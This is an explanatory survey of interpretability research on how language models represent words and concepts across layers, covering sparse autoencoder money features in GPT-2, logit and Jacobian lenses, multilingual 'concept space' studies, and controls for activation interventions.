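A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's vectors from a long list of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, write the approximation as

x ≈ b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_M d_M

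Here x is the model's vector, b is a constant, each d_i is a direction of length 1, and f_i is the feature's activation, or how much of that direction the vector contains. An encoder computes all the activations in one step:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + b_enc)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so most features are off for any given token. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to reduce this loss, where x̂ is the rebuilt vector:

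‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_M)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which makes every unit of activation cost λ.

Reducing one term can increase the other. Take the vector (3, 0.5) from the earlier toy model, with one feature for "money", (1, 0), and one for "weight", (0, 1). Suppose λ is 1. Using 3 units of "money" and 0.5 of "weight" rebuilds the vector exactly, so the total is just the penalty, 3.5. Leaving out "weight" adds a squared error of 0.25 but lowers the penalty by 0.5, for a total of 3.25. Training therefore favours dropping the weaker content, so a feature can be off even though the vector contains a little of what the feature represents.

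In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom (2024) trained a separate dictionary of 24,576 features for each of the model's 12 layers. Replacing the model's vectors with ones rebuilt from these features raised its prediction loss from 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) calls these dictionaries the de facto reference release for GPT-2 small.

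Layers are numbered from zero, and each dictionary reads the residual stream just before the layer it is named after. The "layer 0" dictionary therefore reads the embedding plus GPT-2's position vector, the "layer 1" dictionary reads vectors that have passed through one layer, and the "layer 9" dictionary reads vectors that have passed through nine.

### What a label is based on

Neuronpedia labels a feature by giving a language model some texts that activate it, with the activation at each token, and prompting the model for a short description. The site also lists the tokens that the feature promotes, which it finds by applying the logit lens to the feature's direction. The activating texts show when the feature is on, while the promoted tokens suggest how it affects the output.

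Neuronpedia's label for the layer-5 "worth" feature, "mentions of financial value or worth", is reasonable but leaves out a lot. The strongest activations fit the label. The feature reaches about 30 on "worth" in a sentence about transfers worth some 12 billion dollars, and 28 in one about banknotes eaten by termites. It falls to 18 in "This country is worth dying for" and 11 in "Also worth noting". But it reaches 21 on the last part of "Woolworths", "Butterworth" and "Haynesworth", about as high as for a Picasso drawing thought to be worth £100,000.

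The feature must be responding to "worth" itself and the words before it, such as "transfers" or "banknotes", because the causal mask hides the sum of money that comes after. This may explain why the activation is only 6 in a sentence about something "worth far more than just five pounds", where the words just before "worth" have little to do with money. None of the ten most promoted tokens is the name of a currency, and two of them, "iness" and "ily", would complete "worthiness" and "worthily". A better description might be "the letters 'worth', especially where a price is likely to follow".

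Neuronpedia labels one feature in the layer-1 dictionary "references to currency or coin denominations", which is the most relevant label for the early-layer claim. But the tokens this feature promotes include "itals", "ITAL", "itol", "TION" and "TAIN", which would turn "cap" into "capitals", "CAPITAL", "capitol", "CAPTION" and "CAPTAIN". The feature may respond to a piece of a word that happened to appear in texts about money. It is active on only about 3 tokens in 100,000, so the labelling model may have seen it in few different contexts. A simple check would be to compare its activation on "cap" in unrelated sentences with its activation on "dollar" and "yen". Until someone does that, the label is weak evidence that GPT-2 represents currency after one layer.

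A feature in the layer-0 dictionary has a similar problem. According to Neuronpedia, one model labelled it "currency symbols or related financial representations", and another suggested financial and programming terms. The feature promotes "¢" most strongly, then "£", but "¡", "ª" and "§" follow closely, and the dollar sign isn't in the top ten. Those five symbols are close together in a standard character table, so the feature seems to group symbols by type at least as much as by meaning.

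The same problem occurs in other models. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature labelled as mentions of coffee that was active on "caffeine" and "Espresso", but also on the start of "coffin" and on "coffee" inside a string of gibberish. Bloom warns that the texts that activate a feature most strongly can be very misleading. A label is therefore a hypothesis about when a feature will be active, and testing it requires new texts, including some that contain the same spelling without the meaning.

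### Money features from the embedding to layer 9

With those cautions, several GPT-2 features do seem to concern money. The table leaves out most variants of the same word.

| Layers completed | Entry | Apparent subject | Among its most promoted tokens | Active on about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neuronpedia 1018 | "dollar" | dollar, dime, penny, pound, yen | 1 token in 14,000 |
| 0 | Neuronpedia 21221 | small coins | penny, dime, nickel, dollar | 1 in 5,600 |
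| 2 | Neuronpedia 19180 | "dollar" | dollar, sterling, cents | 1 in 7,700 |
| 5 | Neuronpedia 415 | amounts of money | apiece, USD, per, worth | 1 in 1,400 |
| 9 | Neuronpedia 4914 | "dollar" | sterling, dollar, hegemony, peg, converter | 1 in 2,300 |
| 9 | Neuronpedia 12776 | euros or currency signs | signs for the euro, pound and dollar | 1 in 4,000 |
| 9 | Neuronpedia 15608 | prices | euros, dollars, cents, yen, yuan | 1 in 450 |
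| 9 | Neuronpedia 1545 | currency in general | currencies, coins, sterling, yen | 1 in 155 |

The three "dollar" features have nearly the same label but promote different tokens. The one in the embedding promotes forms of "dollar" and names of other money. The one after nine layers promotes tokens such as "hegemony", "peg" and "converter", which could plausibly follow "dollar". The layer-5 feature for amounts promotes words that often follow a price, as in "five dollars apiece" or "five dollars per hour". The layer-9 feature for prices promotes the unit that follows a number. These two features seem to represent roles in a phrase, which a list of money words would not capture.

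The general currency feature at layer 9 is active on about one token in 155, about 90 times as often as the "dollar" feature in the embedding. That seems too often for a feature that responds only to currency names. It may stay active throughout passages about money, which would fit one of its labels, "references to currency and economic conditions".

Depth seems to change the kind of feature as well as its label, but some of the change was inevitable. The embedding has no information about context, so its features can't represent a word's role in a phrase. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a direction close to the embedding of "dollar" will promote "dollar" under the logit lens whether or not the model ever uses it that way. Comparing layers 2 and 9 is more informative, and layer 9 still has a "dollar" feature alongside the broader ones.

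Broader surveys of features report a similar progression. In *From Input to Output* (2026), features at layer 0 often captured pieces of words, capital letters and punctuation, those at layer 6 captured lexical associations, and many at layer 18 had deeper semantic content. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found word parts and function words in early layers and multi-word phrases in middle ones. Both papers' descriptions depend on people or models interpreting the features, so they have the same weaknesses as labels.

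*The Grounding Gap* (2026) looked for features in the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B that were active for particular nouns, and found that before layers 15 to 17 few of them corresponded to the next token. The count was about 1,500 at layer 17 and 3,500 by layer 24. This fits a shift from describing the text so far to choosing the next word, though the count alone doesn't show what the features do.

Training settings can also produce differences between layers. Bloom used the same sparsity penalty for every layer, but GPT-2's vectors grow longer with depth, so the penalty had less influence in later layers. The average number of active features per token rose from 12 in the embedding to 71 at layer 9. Later dictionaries can therefore use more features to describe a token, which may be part of why layer 9 has so many money features.

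### Whether a feature persists

The residual stream keeps whatever earlier layers wrote unless a later one removes it, but the evidence doesn't clearly show that a money feature stays on once it turns on at "pound".

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, compared feature directions in the dictionaries of neighbouring layers. In GPT-2 small, 86.8% of the features in the embedding had no close match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.3) after the first layer. Only 16% lacked a match between layers 1 and 2, and 60 to 70% of features persisted at later steps. Gemma-2-2B also lost the most features at the start. The GPT-2 result agrees with the sharp turn that Chang and Bergen measured in the first layer using a different method.

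Features that responded to a single word persisted better than others, with a standardised score of 10.7 against 4.0. The "dollar" feature in the embedding may therefore have a closer match at layer 2 than most features do. Similar labels don't establish this, so checking it would require comparing the two features' directions.

A matching direction in the next dictionary also doesn't mean that the feature is active for the same token. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single dictionary on the vectors from every layer, mainly on Pythia models. Over 10 million tokens, most features were active at several layers, but for any one token, a feature was usually active at only one. The researchers had expected features to switch on at some layer and remain active. A feature's variance across layers for a single token was only about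 1 to 10% of its overall variance.

Lawson and colleagues got qualitatively similar results when they first put the vectors through a tuned lens to correct for rotated coordinates. If the same holds for a money word, a currency feature might be on after layer 2 and off after layer 6, with a different feature representing the word by then. The model could still have the information that "pound" is a unit of money, so researchers who track one feature from layer to layer can wrongly conclude that the model has lost it.

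### Why early features decode poorly

Many early features promote tokens that make no sense together, even when the texts that activate them have an obvious theme. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, trace this to the effects that the logit lens leaves out. A feature can affect the output directly, by staying in the residual stream until the end, or indirectly, by changing what later attention and feed-forward blocks write. If two blocks follow, with Jacobians J_1 and J_2, a small change passes through

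(I + J_2)(I + J_1) = I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2 J_1

The logit lens keeps only the term I, the direct path, and each further block doubles the number of terms. In GPT-2 small, a feature after layer 11 has two blocks ahead of it and therefore four terms, while a feature after layer 2 has 20 blocks ahead and over a million terms. Most of the omitted terms may be tiny, but with so many of them, the lens can miss more.

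Lee and colleagues' Query Lens keeps all the terms, including the indirect effects. It applies the same kind of calculation as the Jacobian lens to a single feature. To test it, they artificially raised a feature's activation and recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's output. On GPT-2 small, the logit lens predicted about three of the 25 on average, and the Query Lens about four. The relative gain was larger for early features, but both methods did worse on them.

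The Query Lens predicted what activates a feature much better than the ordinary logit lens did. Lee and colleagues worked backwards from the encoder to the embeddings to find tokens that would raise the feature's activation. These accounted for 39% of the tokens that most activated GPT-2's features in real text, compared with 12% for the logit lens's tokens. What activates a feature was also easiest to predict in early layers. For an early feature that might concern money, the activating tokens are therefore better evidence than the tokens it promotes.

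Early features can have describable effects on the output even when they decode poorly. In *From Input to Output*, an AI agent wrote explanations of features and revised them after tests. Its initial explanations of output effects scored 0.230 at layer 0 and 0.468 at layer 24. After revision, they scored 0.682 and 0.697. Much of the gap between the two layers seems to have come from the initial explanations.

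### Whether currency is special

The simplest reason currency features appear in early layers may be that the embeddings of currency words are already similar. The "dollar" feature in the embedding promotes "dime", "penny", "pound" and "yen" before any layer has run. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score its predictions, so the embeddings of those words partly align with the direction for "dollar".

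Training would give currency words similar vectors without any special treatment of money. "Dollar" and "yen" both appear after "fell against the", and similar words follow each of them, so a model predicts better if it treats them alike, which similar vectors make easy. Early layers can then add words that often appear next to the currency word, such as "sterling" after "pound", and associated words stored in the feed-forward blocks. In the table, "sterling" appears among the tokens for "dollar" at layer 2 but not in the embedding, as expected if early layers add such words, but one pair of features isn't enough to establish that they do.

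The embedding dictionary's small size may make the grouping more pronounced. It has only about half as many features as GPT-2 has tokens, and about a fifth of them are never active, so many words have to share features. "Penny" and "dime" share a feature in this dictionary but might have separate ones in a larger one. Cho and colleagues found that wider dictionaries contain more features devoted to a single word.

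These findings also apply beyond money. Bloom found a "President" feature at layer 2 that promotes the first names of presidents. Bogdan's probes and the relevance lens also showed familiar associations in early layers for everyday objects, foods and cities.

Cho and colleagues sorted single-word features from six models into categories. Ordinary nouns were the largest category, at 52%, while proper nouns made up 8.4% and function words 4.6%. Money isn't among the five categories they report in detail, although some minor categories account for another 31%. These results give no sign that money has an unusual place, but they don't test whether it does.

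In Feucht and colleagues' arithmetic with word vectors, context helped with currencies but not with capital cities. This is slight evidence against currencies having an especially strong early representation of their category, since such a representation might have made context less necessary. But the experiment wasn't designed to compare categories at each depth, and ambiguous currency names could explain the result.

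Money features also appear in later layers. Besides those at layer 9 of GPT-2 small, Neuronpedia lists a coin feature after 13 of the 18 layers of Gemma-2B-IT, a small chat model from Google. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* mentions a feature for monetary values at layer 20 of another model. The way people find such features also creates a bias. The GPT-2 dictionaries contain about 295,000 features, so a search for "currency" will find features in many layers, as would a search for "fruit" or "weather".

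These studies support the claim that money words, like many other words, show their familiar category early. None of them supports a special link between early layers and currency. A test for such a link would compare currencies with sets of fruits, cities and musical instruments, matched for frequency and number of tokens, and measure how well features or probes separate each set from the rest at each layer. Currency would be special if it separated earlier or more strongly than the other sets in several models and in dictionaries of different sizes.

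### "Pound" with the clue before and after

An ambiguous money word makes it easier to tell a stored category from one the model has worked out. The sentences below are constructed examples, and the table lists what a reading could show, not results from any model.

| Sentences | Where the clue is | Can the vectors at "pound" differ? |
|---|---|---|
| "The bank paid her one pound" and "The parcel weighed just one pound" | before "pound" | not in the embedding, but after any layer |
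| "She had bought a pound coin" and "She had bought a pound cake" | after "pound" | no, at any layer |

In the first pair, "pound" is the sixth word in both sentences. If each word is one token, GPT-2 starts with the same vector for "pound" in both, because the embedding and the position are the same. A currency feature that is active on that vector must be active in both sentences. It would show only that the token "pound" is associated with money, which is lexical information.

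After one layer, attention could have brought in information from "bank" or "weighed". If a currency feature is active in both sentences, the model may not have used that information yet, or it may have registered the weight sense through another feature while leaving the association with money in place. If the feature is active only after "bank", context has made a difference. But if it is just as active at the last word of "The bank paid her one visit", its activity comes from the surrounding words.

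The "dollar" feature promotes "pound", but "pound" may not activate it. The feature's direction determines which words it promotes, while the encoder determines whether it activates, and the encoder can output zero for a vector that leans only slightly towards "dollar". Only running the feature on "pound" would show whether it is active there. Running features for units of weight on "pound" as well would show whether its embedding leans more towards money than towards weight.

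In the second pair, the causal mask keeps the clue out of the vector at "pound", but the vector may still contain a mixture of meanings, such as a strong money component and a weaker one for weight. A sparse autoencoder might drop the weaker component, as in the toy case, and return only a currency feature. The model would then appear to have confidently interpreted the word as money, even though the vector represented both meanings.

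Minegishi and colleagues provide some evidence about the effect of clues that come before a word. They gave GPT-2 small 1,112 pairs of contexts for ambiguous words such as "space" and checked whether the most active feature at the word was the same in both contexts. The word had the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. When the meanings differed, the top features were more likely to differ in deeper layers. Features trained on the output of attention separated the meanings better than features from the residual stream or the feed-forward blocks, as one would expect if attention brings in the clue. If "pound" follows this pattern, money and weight would be more likely to share a top feature in early layers than in later ones.

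## When a word becomes a concept: evidence from translation and ambiguity

In deeper layers of GPT-2 small, the two senses of an ambiguous word were less likely to share a top feature. But a feature for one sense of "space" could still be specific to that English word. Translation is a stricter test of whether a feature represents a concept, because English "flower", French "fleur" and Chinese "hua" have little in common except their meaning.

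### Translating "fleur" into Chinese

In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues asked whether Llama 2 passes through English when it works with other languages. Almost 90% of the model's training text was English and only 0.13% was Chinese, though the Chinese text still came to about 2.6 billion tokens. The researchers tested all three sizes of the model, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers.

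The prompts left little doubt about the next word. A translation prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" and the label for Chinese, and ended with an opening quotation mark. Other prompts asked the model to repeat a word or to supply a missing word from a short description.

The 139 Chinese words were all single tokens with single-token English translations, so the researchers could read the probabilities of each word and its translation directly from the logit lens. They repeated the tests in German, French and Russian, leaving out words that began with the same token as their English translation. They avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match the model's final output, which would probably have hidden any English in the intermediate layers.

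The results for translation into Chinese in the 80-layer model fell into three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the readout | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how widely a readout spreads its probability. An even spread over all 32,000 tokens would give about 15 bits, so the readouts in the first half were close to uniform. One or two bits is equivalent to a choice between two and four equally likely tokens. (Token energy, explained below, measures how closely a vector resembles the rows of the unembedding matrix.)

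In the first half of the layers, neither the English "flower" nor the Chinese "hua" had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of "flower" rose sharply and then declined, while that of "hua" grew slowly, overtook it and rose steeply in the last five layers. The same pattern appeared in the smaller models, the missing-word task and an initial check on Mistral 7B.

These readings come from the quotation mark, where the model is about to write the answer. They therefore show how the model arrives at "hua", but are much weaker evidence of how it represents "fleur" at the word itself. The logit lens often fails in early layers, which may also explain why the readings from the first half of the layers are uninformative.

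### An English word or a shared concept

Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers work in a "concept space" that belongs to no particular language but lies closer to English words than to words in other languages, because the training data contained so much English. They prefer this to the most literal interpretation, which is that the model translates "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into "hua".

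A toy model shows why it is hard to tell these apart with the logit lens. Suppose the first number in a vector measures how strongly it represents the concept of a flower, and the second is positive for Chinese and negative for English. The unembedding matrix has the rows (1, −0.3) for "flower" and (0.7, 1) for "hua".

| Vector | "flower" | "hua" |
|---|---|---|
| Concept only: (3, 0) | 71% | 29% |
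| Concept plus Chinese: (3, 1.5) | 26% | 74% |

The vector (3, 0) contains no information about language, yet the English word "flower" ranks first. A readout consists of tokens, and a token that means "flower" nearly always belongs to some language, so a language-free concept will look like a word from whichever language has the best-aligned row.

Wendler and colleagues tried to get past this problem by measuring token energy. They took the cosine similarity between a vector and each row of the unembedding matrix, squared the results and averaged them. They then divided this by the average squared cosine similarity among the rows themselves and took the square root. A vector scores 100% if it is as similar to the rows as a typical row is.

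Token energy stayed at about 20% while English dominated and rose only when Chinese took over. The lack of an earlier rise is only weak evidence that the model hadn't fully prepared "flower" as an output before translating it, because token energy reached just 30% even when the Chinese word was nearly ready. A middle-layer vector could also contain the English word along with a lot of other content, such as the target language, which would keep its token energy low. The measure therefore shows that these vectors contain much more than an English word, but not that the English word is absent.

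The repetition task gives another reason to doubt the literal interpretation. The English word usually appeared first even when the model only had to copy a German, French or Russian word, which requires no translation. The researchers suggest that the model had to understand the prompt to recognise the task, and that doing so took it through the concept space.

When the model copied Chinese, however, the probability of the Chinese word rose at least as fast as that of the English one. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. Some of the apparent preference for English may come from the tokeniser, because a word with its own token has a single direction that the model can use from the start.

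### Whether the output matrix favours English

Northeastern's *Week 1*, a page of course notes on interpretability, raises a more basic objection. The unembedding matrix was also trained mostly on English text, so it might turn almost any vector into English tokens. The English readouts would then reflect the matrix and reveal nothing about the middle layers.

The results rule out the strongest version of this objection, that the matrix turns every vector into English, because it produced nearly uniform readouts for the first 40 layers. A general preference for English would raise the probability of "house" and "Tuesday" as much as that of "flower", but the readouts favoured the correct translation. The vectors must therefore contain something specific to the word's meaning.

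A weaker version is still possible, in which the vector supplies the meaning and the matrix determines which language's word comes first, as in the toy model. But this is nearly the same as the concept-space interpretation, since the claim that English words lie closer to the concept is about the rows of the matrix. The objection therefore weakens the idea that the model literally translates into English more than it weakens the idea of a shared concept.

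The Jacobian lens gave a similar result on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it doesn't settle the matter because it uses the same matrix as the logit lens. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a prompt asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". In the middle layers, the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer and the word "Chinese".

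Northeastern also points out that English readouts could be by-products that the model never uses. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the vector's components along the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer". The model's answer changed from the Chinese word for "big" to the one for "long".

So in this example, the model used what the English readout showed. The answer stayed in Chinese, which suggests that the model represented the meaning and the output language at least partly separately. But the successful swap doesn't show that the direction is specific to English, because a direction that raises the score of the English word "big" may also raise the score of its Chinese equivalent.

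### Models trained on other mixtures of languages

If English comes first because of the training data, a different mix of languages should change the result. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, compared three models: Aya-23-8B, which Cohere trained to handle 23 languages; Llama 3.1 8B, trained mostly on English; and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a version of Llama 2 with extensive further training on Chinese. They applied the logit lens while the models translated words and added up the probabilities of synonyms in each of 13 languages.

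When Llama 3.1 translated from English into Chinese, English dominated until the final layers, while in Chinese-LLaMA, Chinese dominated through most of the model. Aya showed several languages in layers 20 to 27 of 32, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. English was still the strongest, although Aya's developers had aimed for a balanced mixture. Across 54 translation tasks, Aya's pattern differed significantly from Llama's for 8 of the 13 languages.

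These results support a link between training data and the language that appears in middle layers. They are less useful for deciding whether this link comes from the vectors or the output matrix, because different training changes both. The Chinese-LLaMA example also isn't strong evidence for a Chinese pivot, since Chinese was the target language and the model could have been producing its answer early.

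The Japanese tokens in Aya are more interesting, because the task gave the model no reason to output Japanese. Trinley and colleagues suggest that Aya draws on relationships between languages. The two languages also share many written characters, though the data set was designed to limit overlap between their tokens. Under either explanation, several languages become more likely at once, which fits a shared concept better than a single intermediate step through English.

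### Changing only the script

Transliteration is a useful comparison with translation because it changes a word's script but keeps its sound. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, gave Llama 2 13B the Malayalam word for "tiger" and asked for the same word in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. In layers 20 to 40, before the Devanagari characters appeared, the logit lens showed "ka", "adu" and "va", which spell out "kaduva" in Latin letters.

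During transliteration, the later half of the model represented how a word sounds or is spelled. This makes sense because the task depends on the word's form and hardly at all on its meaning. What a layer represents therefore depends on the task as well as on the layer's depth, and a middle layer's representation can differ greatly from the input script while still representing a particular word.

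Llama 3.1 8B produced these romanised pieces when converting Malayalam into any of five scripts. The researchers measured their frequency only in the last ten layers, so the result doesn't show at which layer the pieces first appear.

They also compared 900 sentences in Hindi and Arabic with romanised versions. The vectors for the two versions became less similar with depth, and a probe's accuracy at telling the scripts apart rose from near chance to near perfect in the later layers. The low early accuracy is odd, because different scripts use different tokens, so even the embeddings should be enough to identify the script. The result is better evidence that later layers separate the scripts strongly than that early layers don't distinguish them.

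Activation patching gives more direct evidence about the choice of script. The researchers copied the outputs of individual attention heads from a run on Hindi in Devanagari into a run on romanised Hindi. Five heads in layers 20 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B had large effects. Patching all five throughout generation switched the output to Devanagari every time, while patching them only for the first token worked 36% of the time. No comparably small group of heads switched the output from Devanagari to Latin letters.

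This test measures the model's output text, so it doesn't depend on decoding an intermediate vector. It shows that a few components in the later layers can determine a word's written form. Gurgurov and colleagues interpret the difference between the two directions as a sign that Latin script is the model's default, which would resemble the bias toward English in Llama 2's middle layers.

### Three bands of layers

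The translation experiments track one answer at a time. Gurnee and colleagues used ordinary text to look for broader changes across 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5. They place the middle band from about 38% to about 92% of the model's depth.

The researchers first compared the Jacobian-lens directions themselves. At each layer, they measured how similar each token's direction was to every other token's, such as "dog" to "cat" and "dog" to "Tuesday". They then used centred kernel alignment to compare these similarities between layers. Rotating all the directions together from one layer to the next wouldn't affect the comparison, because it leaves their similarities unchanged. The layers formed three groups: roughly the first third, a long middle group and a small group at the end.

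Three properties of the readouts changed at about the same depths:

| Measure | Before about 38% | Middle band | After about 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the model's next token | near zero | rises slowly | rises steeply |
| Peakedness, or how far a few tokens stand out | near zero | higher | falls |
| Persistence of the top token across nearby positions | near chance | high | falls towards chance |

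Persistence is the most relevant to abstraction, because a topic such as money can last for a whole sentence, while a readout tied to the current word should change with every word. A lens that always returned the same filler token would also look persistent, but the researchers compared their results with a version in which they shuffled the positions. A constant filler would score just as highly after shuffling, so it can't explain the difference between the original and shuffled scores.

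The percentages are only approximate boundaries. Gurnee and colleagues note that sampling only 25 layers makes the changes look sharper, and that some models change more gradually. All the measurements also depend on the Jacobian lens, so the boundary at 38% may partly mark the depth at which that lens starts to work.

In the largest Llama 2, English became dominant at layer 41 of 80 (51% of the way through) and Chinese at layer 71 (89%). The later boundary is close to the one in Sonnet 4.5, but the earlier one is not, perhaps because intermediate concepts often appear in later layers with the logit lens than with the Jacobian lens, or because the models differ.

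### From "shark" to a list of animals

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows how a familiar category develops as a model reads more words. They applied the Jacobian lens at each comma as Sonnet 4.5 read a comma-separated list. After "shark", the readout included "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, animal names dominated the readout, including names that hadn't appeared in the list.

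Both readouts come from 79% of the way through the model, well inside the middle band. Yet "submarine" is a word associated with "shark", not a more abstract version of it, just as the relevance lens found "Japan" for "sushi" in an early layer. So a readout from a deep layer can still be mostly lexical when the model has read only one word. The shift to animals in general came from the other seven words, so context mattered as well as depth.

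The researchers then used lists of 80 words. They counted a word as present if it ranked in the top 25 at any layer of the middle band. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words already read were present at each comma, and this number didn't grow with the list. At the 79% layer alone, only one or two were present. When all 80 words belonged to one category, nearly all of them were present after the first few items. The model hadn't yet read most of these words, so it must have inferred them from the category.

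When a list changed from animals to colours, colours dominated the readout after a single colour word. In lists of four categories, words from the old category disappeared from the readout within a few words of each change. This suggests the model wasn't storing each animal separately.

But the animal names could also be next-word predictions, since the word after a comma in a list of animals is likely to be another animal. "Swimming" after "shark" is harder to explain this way, though it appeared before there was much evidence of what kind of list it was. A clearer test would follow the animals with an unrelated sentence and check whether animal names remained in the readout when an animal was no longer a likely next word.

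### Two countries in one vector

The last experiment reads the vector at the word itself, and its main measurement uses no lens. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' embeddings:

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

If A is France and B is China, α = 0 gives the ordinary embedding of "China", α = 1 gives that of "France", and α = 0.5 gives an equal mix of the two. The researchers used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences, varied α from 0 to 1, and recorded the vector at that position in every layer.

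They then measured where each vector h lay on the line between the two unmixed vectors, h_B and h_A, from the same sentence and layer. One can write this as

share = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

The share is 0 for pure China and 1 for pure France. In early layers, it roughly matched the proportion of France in the input, so 40% France gave a share of around 0.4. From about 38% of the model's depth, the share was usually near 0 or 1, and it switched sharply between them at some value of α.

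An average share of 0.5 could mean that every sentence's vector blended the two countries equally, or that half the vectors represented one country and half the other. To find out which, the researchers looked at individual vectors for the most evenly balanced mixtures. Most had shares near 0.5 in early layers but near 0 or 1 in later layers, so by then the vector for each sentence usually represented one country.

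The change took place over a range of layers. The increase in α needed to raise the share from 10% to 90% fell steeply between about 21% and 42% of the model's depth. The part of the vector along the Jacobian-lens directions settled first. About halfway through the model, that part was clearly close to one country or the other in most cases, while much of the rest of the vector was still near 0.5.

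This is the best evidence that the boundary near 38% reflects a change in the model and not just in the lens. It is weaker evidence of abstraction, because choosing between the words "France" and "China" would produce the same result as choosing between the countries they name. Mixing "France" with its German name, "Frankreich", would be more informative, because the two unmixed vectors should become very similar in the middle layers if those layers represent only the country.

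The inputs are also artificial. No token has an embedding halfway between "France" and "China", and a network may push any unfamiliar input towards the nearest familiar one. Gurnee and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers gradually changed one input into another and found stable regions with sharp boundaries in middle layers. Settling on one option may therefore be a general property of these layers.

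For the same reason, the experiment can't show when a model selects one sense of "pound". That token occurs many times in training, so the model may have learned to keep both the money and weight senses available until "coin" or "cake" follows. Training included no mixtures of France and China from which it could learn something similar.

### The return to particular words

There is stronger evidence that the last layers return to particular words than that the layers before them become more abstract, partly because the architecture requires the return. The final vector has to give one token a higher score than every other. The concept that "flower" and "hua" share isn't enough to choose between them, so at some point the model has to add the language and the exact form.

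Like the late rises in Llama 2 and Sonnet 4.5, evidence from individual neurons suggests that much of this step comes late. Trinley and colleagues looked for feed-forward neurons in Aya whose activity identified particular mixtures of languages, and found them mostly in layers 27 to 31, with a pronounced peak in the last layer.

The change is easiest to see when the model is asked to think about something unrelated to the next token. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence that contained "crookedly". At the piece "ook", intermediate readouts included "fruit" and "thoughts", and "orange" ranked first across a range of layers. In the final layers, the readout switched to "edly", which completes the word.

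Abstraction seems to rise into the middle layers and fall again in the final ones. The layer where the rise begins is uncertain because it depends on the lens and the model. The middle layers also keep some lexical information, as "submarine" and the romanised Malayalam show, so the rise and fall describe a shift in the balance between lexical and conceptual information in a vector.

The curve also depends on where one reads the vector. At the quotation mark in the translation prompt, the model moves from a concept to the word for that concept. At "pound" in "She paid a pound for the apples", a prediction of the next word, "for", replaces any abstract representation of "pound".

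## Interventions: does the model use what the reading shows?

A layer can hold information that no later layer uses, so finding "money" in the vector at "pound" doesn't show that the model would behave differently without it. To find out, researchers change the vector and see what happens to the output.

### Four claims about one reading

It is easy to run together four claims about a reading, but each needs different evidence:

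| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | "money" ranks highly at "pound" | the same method doesn't return "money" at "giraffe" |
| Agreed | a lens and a probe both find money there | the methods don't share the parts that could mislead them |
| Has an effect | removing the money direction changes the output | a comparison with the unaltered run |
| Specific | the removal affects answers about money and little else | other directions of the same size, and questions unrelated to money |

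Agreement between the logit lens and the Jacobian lens (J-lens) is weaker evidence than it seems, because both use the model's output matrix. A lens and a probe have less in common, but both could still show content that the model doesn't use.

Two studies show that a direction can distinguish between cases without being effective for changing the model's behavior. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a probe distinguished cases where an error in a model's written reasoning carried through to later steps from cases where it didn't. Adding the probe's direction to the model's vectors at layer 21 changed the error rate no more than adding random directions did. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared several directions for steering Llama 3.1 8B between conflicting instructions, such as answering in JSON or in plain text. The direction that separated the cases best scored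 0.156 on the steering measure and caused refusals and repetition, while an average of four probes' directions scored 0.530.

An intervention can also have a clear effect without showing which content caused it. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to copy the vector at "Tower" after layer 20, from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of". The prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". The logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for this vector. But the patch replaced the whole vector, so the change could have come from "France", from "Paris" or from something that the lens missed.

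*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) narrows this down with several controls that would suit most such transplants. Replacing a vector with itself should not change the output, and neither should transplanting a vector into a place that no later component reads. Random noise of the same size as the transplant shows how much damage any disturbance that large would do.

Random directions are the most common control. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a language direction at layer 18 of a small Qwen model turned English output almost entirely Chinese (a ratio of 0.994, compared with 0.027 for random directions of the same length). A related direction is a stricter control, because it could disturb the same computation. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used this control on 25 prompts, most of which presupposed something false. Removing the J-lens direction for the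 false answer produced 11 corrections. Removing the direction for the true answer disturbed the output just as much but produced no corrections. Removing a random or unrelated direction also produced none.

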